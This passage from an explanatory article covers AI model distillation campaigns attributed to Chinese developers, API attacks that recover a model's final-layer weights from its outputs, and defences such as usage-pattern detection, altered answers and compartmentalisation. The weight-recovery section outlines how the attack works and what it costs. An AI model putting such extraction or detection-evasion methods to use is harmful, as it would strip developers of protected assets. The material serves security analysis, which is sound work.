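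R1 has 671 billion weights, so part of the gap comes from the students' smaller size. A company with a larger student might get closer. But the tests cover subjects the examples were meant to teach. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style well but gained little on tasks that were rare in their training examples.

It is hard to say how much of their progress Chinese developers owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' operations called it one factor among several. According to The Insider, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some tests but stayed behind Fable 5. Such results don't show how much of K3's performance came from distilling Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work.

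The agencies also object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The purchase price can't have been a large part of that true cost. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost under $5,000. Even ten billion at ten times that price would cost under $500,000. By distilling, DeepSeek would have saved the cost of producing equally good data itself.

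### Recovering actual weights through the API

Some attacks do recover real weights from a model's responses. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every possible token:

z = W·h

There are far more possible tokens than internal numbers, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, used this fact to recover W, up to a change of coordinates, for two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also worked out d for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

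The last layer is a small part of a large model. With 200,000 possible tokens and a d of 10,000, it would have two billion weights, or 0.2% of a trillion-weight model. The layers below it are much harder to recover because outsiders never see their inputs or outputs.

Text answers alone also carry too little information to determine all the weights exactly. A trillion weights at 16 bits each can hold 16 trillion bits, and one token carries at most about 16 bits, so the task would take something like a trillion tokens. The agencies allege billions. A customer can't make the server hide the weights in its answers, as an intruder who controls the server could.

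### Defending against permitted requests

Distillation skips all four steps of a weight theft, so encryption and two-person approval don't protect against it. Recomputing answers to look for hidden data wouldn't help either, because the model did produce those answers.

A cap on outgoing data would have to be tight enough to stop ordinary business before it stopped distillation. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes, the total would be 115 gigabytes in three months. That is 1.3 gigabytes a day, from a service that might send out three terabytes a day.

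Individual accounts can look harmless too. Anthropic said the Alibaba campaign used about 25,000 fake accounts. If all were active throughout, they averaged only about 13 requests a day each, so a developer has to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes the measures the agencies recommend, most of which can also affect honest customers.

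| Measure | How it works | Possible cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer verifies who is behind an account | Delays and less privacy |
| Usage patterns | It looks for use around the clock, new accounts that reach their limits at once, and accounts that act in step | A business that runs automated jobs all night looks similar |
| Altered answers | It varies its answers, shortens the reasoning or moves suspects to a weaker model without telling them | Someone wrongly suspected pays for worse answers and doesn't know it |
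| Shared intelligence | Developers and cloud companies exchange addresses and timing patterns | One company's mistake can follow a customer to the others |

False alarms do the most harm when a developer alters its answers to suspected distillers. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 100 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and about 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Developers could limit this harm by having a person confirm each case before altering any answers. The agencies also want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told when a model changes, because they might otherwise test a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

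Hiding the model's reasoning affects every customer. Инк reports that Anthropic now shows only a summary by default, which makes the transcripts less useful for training but also makes it harder for customers to see why an answer went wrong. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google made a similar change to Gemini, probably for the same reason, although early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's visible output. Adding random noise to answers is another option, but it can make them less accurate for everyone.

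Distillers also adapt. Anthropic says that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot's alleged use of real customers' questions would make detection even harder, because such questions lack the repetitive structure that helps identify distillers.

Some evidence suggests that the defences work anyway. One unnamed source blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size, so the company was still making progress.

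### Ideas that fit into a conversation

A rival can also copy the knowledge of how to build a model, including training methods and ways to select data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 experts to work out how to protect these algorithmic insights.

Such insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of insights could train a $78 million model for about $28 million. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but an insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state that has those can also use the insight in every later model.

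The experts rated the study's 44 attack vectors, and judged those that involve recruiting people or exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. For weights, they gave bribery the lowest score for the two weakest classes of attacker. One reason weights are harder to obtain this way is that an employee can accidentally reveal an idea in a conference talk or at a party, but can't reveal a trillion weights in conversation.

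A data cap cannot stop this. At one gigabyte a day, a one-page description of a new method would use about a quarter of a second's allowance, and an employee who remembers the method needn't send anything. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a finished product. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve by reasoning at length before answering, other developers knew the approach was worth pursuing.

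The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts they need. It reduces what one spy or careless employee can give away, but also keeps researchers from hearing ideas that would help them. At the higher levels, developers would have to restrict travel and communication and work in isolated buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than weight security does. Linwei Ding's files on Google's data centres contained related know-how, and he needed them for his job.

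### What perfect weight security would still protect

Preventing weight theft would keep rivals from getting the exact model, even if they could still distil it. This matters for more than test scores. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse, while someone who distils it gets only the answers the developer's filters let through. Weight security therefore still helps keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, although a distilled model that learns to reason well may work some of it out.

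Unreleased models would also be safe from distillation, because outsiders can't query them. This matters most for a model that speeds up AI research, which the developer may prefer to use internally. If the developer releases it commercially, distillers can start collecting its answers the same day.

The developer could also still withdraw the model. But it can't take back the answers that distillers have already collected or the student models they have trained, so withdrawal works best early. The longer a developer uses a model internally before selling it, the more it gains from secure weights, provided its researchers' methods have not leaked in the meantime.
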